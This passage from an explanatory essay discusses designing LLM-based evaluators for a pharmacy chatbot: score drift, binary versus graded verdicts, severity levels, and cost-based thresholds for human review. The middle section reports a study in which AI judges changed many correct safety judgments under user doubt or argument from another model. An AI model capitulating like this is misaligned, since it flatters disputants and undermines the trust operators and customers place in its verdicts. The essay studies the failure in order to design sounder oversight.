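Scores can drift when a provider updates the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared older and newer versions of models that graded school essays. All five version changes made the grading stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. With a fixed pass mark, such a shift would change whether many students passed, even though their essays were the same. Sunkavalli removed most of the shift by adjusting the scores to match human grades on 30 to 100 essays. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each update was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

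Drift affects yes-or-no verdicts too, since a stricter model will give more "violation" verdicts, and this weakens drift as an argument against scores. With scores, the pharmacy can rescore some labelled outputs and move the threshold, whereas with only verdicts it may have to rewrite the policy or go back to the old model.

Yes-or-no verdicts are also poor for ranking. When Gondara and colleagues used them to pick the best of several responses, the top score was tied for 77% to 78% of the prompts. If the pharmacy's evaluator flags 2,880 outputs and a pharmacist needs three minutes for each, reading them all takes 144 hours. With only yes-or-no verdicts, the pharmacist can't tell which to read first.

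### Binary and five-point judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by Meta researchers, is one of the few direct comparisons of scores and yes-or-no decisions on safety questions. Nine leading models judged items from six datasets, three of them about safety, using both a binary verdict and a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then challenged each judgment, and the table shows how often the models changed their answers.

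| Challenge | Binary, after one turn | Five-point, after one turn | Binary, after ten turns | Five-point, after ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 0.5% | 26.7% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 10.0% |
| Claim that other reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 22.0% | 43.5% | 39.6% |
| Another model arguing the opposite view | 30.5% | 10.2% | 54.5% | 44.5% |

The table can't show that five-point ratings lead to more stable decisions, although they look more stable in it, because the study counted changes differently for the two formats. Any change in a binary verdict counted, but a five-point rating had to move by at least two levels. A move from 3 to 4 didn't count, even though it would change what happens to the output if the operator's threshold is 4.

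Even with this advantage, the five-point format didn't always perform better. When the researchers claimed that other reviewers disagreed, the models changed more five-point ratings than binary verdicts on two of the three safety datasets. On items from the Aegis dataset, they changed 48.2% of the ratings and 30.7% of the verdicts.

Binary verdicts moved more often towards "unsafe", and five-point ratings more often towards "safe". Across both formats, the share of changes that moved away from the correct answer was 56% to 63% under scripted challenges and 70% when another model did the arguing. The researchers had selected borderline items, so these rates are higher than an operator would see on ordinary content.

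The pharmacy's evaluator normally judges each output once, and nobody argues with it. Without a challenge, the nine models changed only 2% to 9% of their judgments when the researchers repeated the question or altered it trivially. The results under pressure matter when a customer disputes a verdict. The pharmacy should then ask a pharmacist to decide rather than let the customer argue with the evaluator.

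### Combining a verdict with a severity level

An operator can ask for both a verdict and a severity score. The evaluator first decides whether the output breaks each rule, then rates the severity of any violation. The verdict identifies the rule that a customer can dispute, and the pharmacy uses the severity level to decide how to respond. For a violation of rule 1, the software could replace a level 1 answer with a quotation from the label, hold a level 2 answer for a pharmacist, and block a level 3 answer and alert the pharmacist immediately.

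Some violations should count as failures regardless of the other scores. *InvisibleBench* (2025), which tests chatbots that support family caregivers, scores several qualities from 0 to 3 but also defines automatic failures that override the scores, so a chatbot that misses a crisis fails even if its tone is warm. Similarly, the pharmacy shouldn't average a violation of rule 4 with good results on the other three rules.

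### Sending a middle band to human review

An operator can also use two thresholds on a probability score, passing outputs below the lower one, blocking those above the upper one, and sending the rest to a person. The thresholds again follow from the costs. Let *R* be the cost of a review, and suppose the reviewer always decides correctly. Review is the cheapest option when *R* is less than both *pM*, the expected cost of passing the output, and (1 − *p*)*F*, the expected cost of blocking it. This is true when

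*R* / *M* < *p* < 1 − *R* / *F*.

If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 9 and a review costs 0.3, the pharmacy should pass outputs that score below about 0.03, block those above 0.7 and review the rest. The review band narrows as reviews become more expensive. When a review costs 0.9, both thresholds reach 0.1 and the band disappears, leaving the single threshold derived earlier. If reviewers make mistakes, the pharmacy should add the expected cost of those mistakes to *R*.

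This answers part of Wang and Li's objection to a middle category, because the operator can set the width of the band to match the cost of review. But the scores must be reasonably well calibrated and spread out. If a reasoning guard's scores are nearly all zero or one, almost nothing will fall in the band, even if many of its verdicts are wrong.

If the evaluator doesn't provide useful probabilities, the pharmacy can let it answer "uncertain". *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) let evaluators of AI agents give a middle verdict of 0.5 and found that their ranking changed completely when it converted these verdicts to yes or no. But the conversion counted every uncertain verdict as correct, which favoured the evaluators that answered "uncertain" most often, so the result is weaker evidence for a middle verdict than it seems.

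Disagreement between models may be a better way to find the cases that need review. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among the nine models was a better predictor of which judgments would change under pressure than repeated runs of a single model were, with average correlations of 0.59 and 0.42 in magnitude. Running nine models on every output would be expensive, but the pharmacy could run two or three on the outputs near its threshold.

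In live chat, a customer may not be able to wait for a pharmacist to review the message, particularly after an overdose. The software can add the emergency number to the chatbot's reply without a review, instead of blocking the reply. A false alarm then does little harm, because a customer with a cold only sees one unnecessary line. The threshold for adding the number can therefore be far lower than the threshold for blocking a reply.
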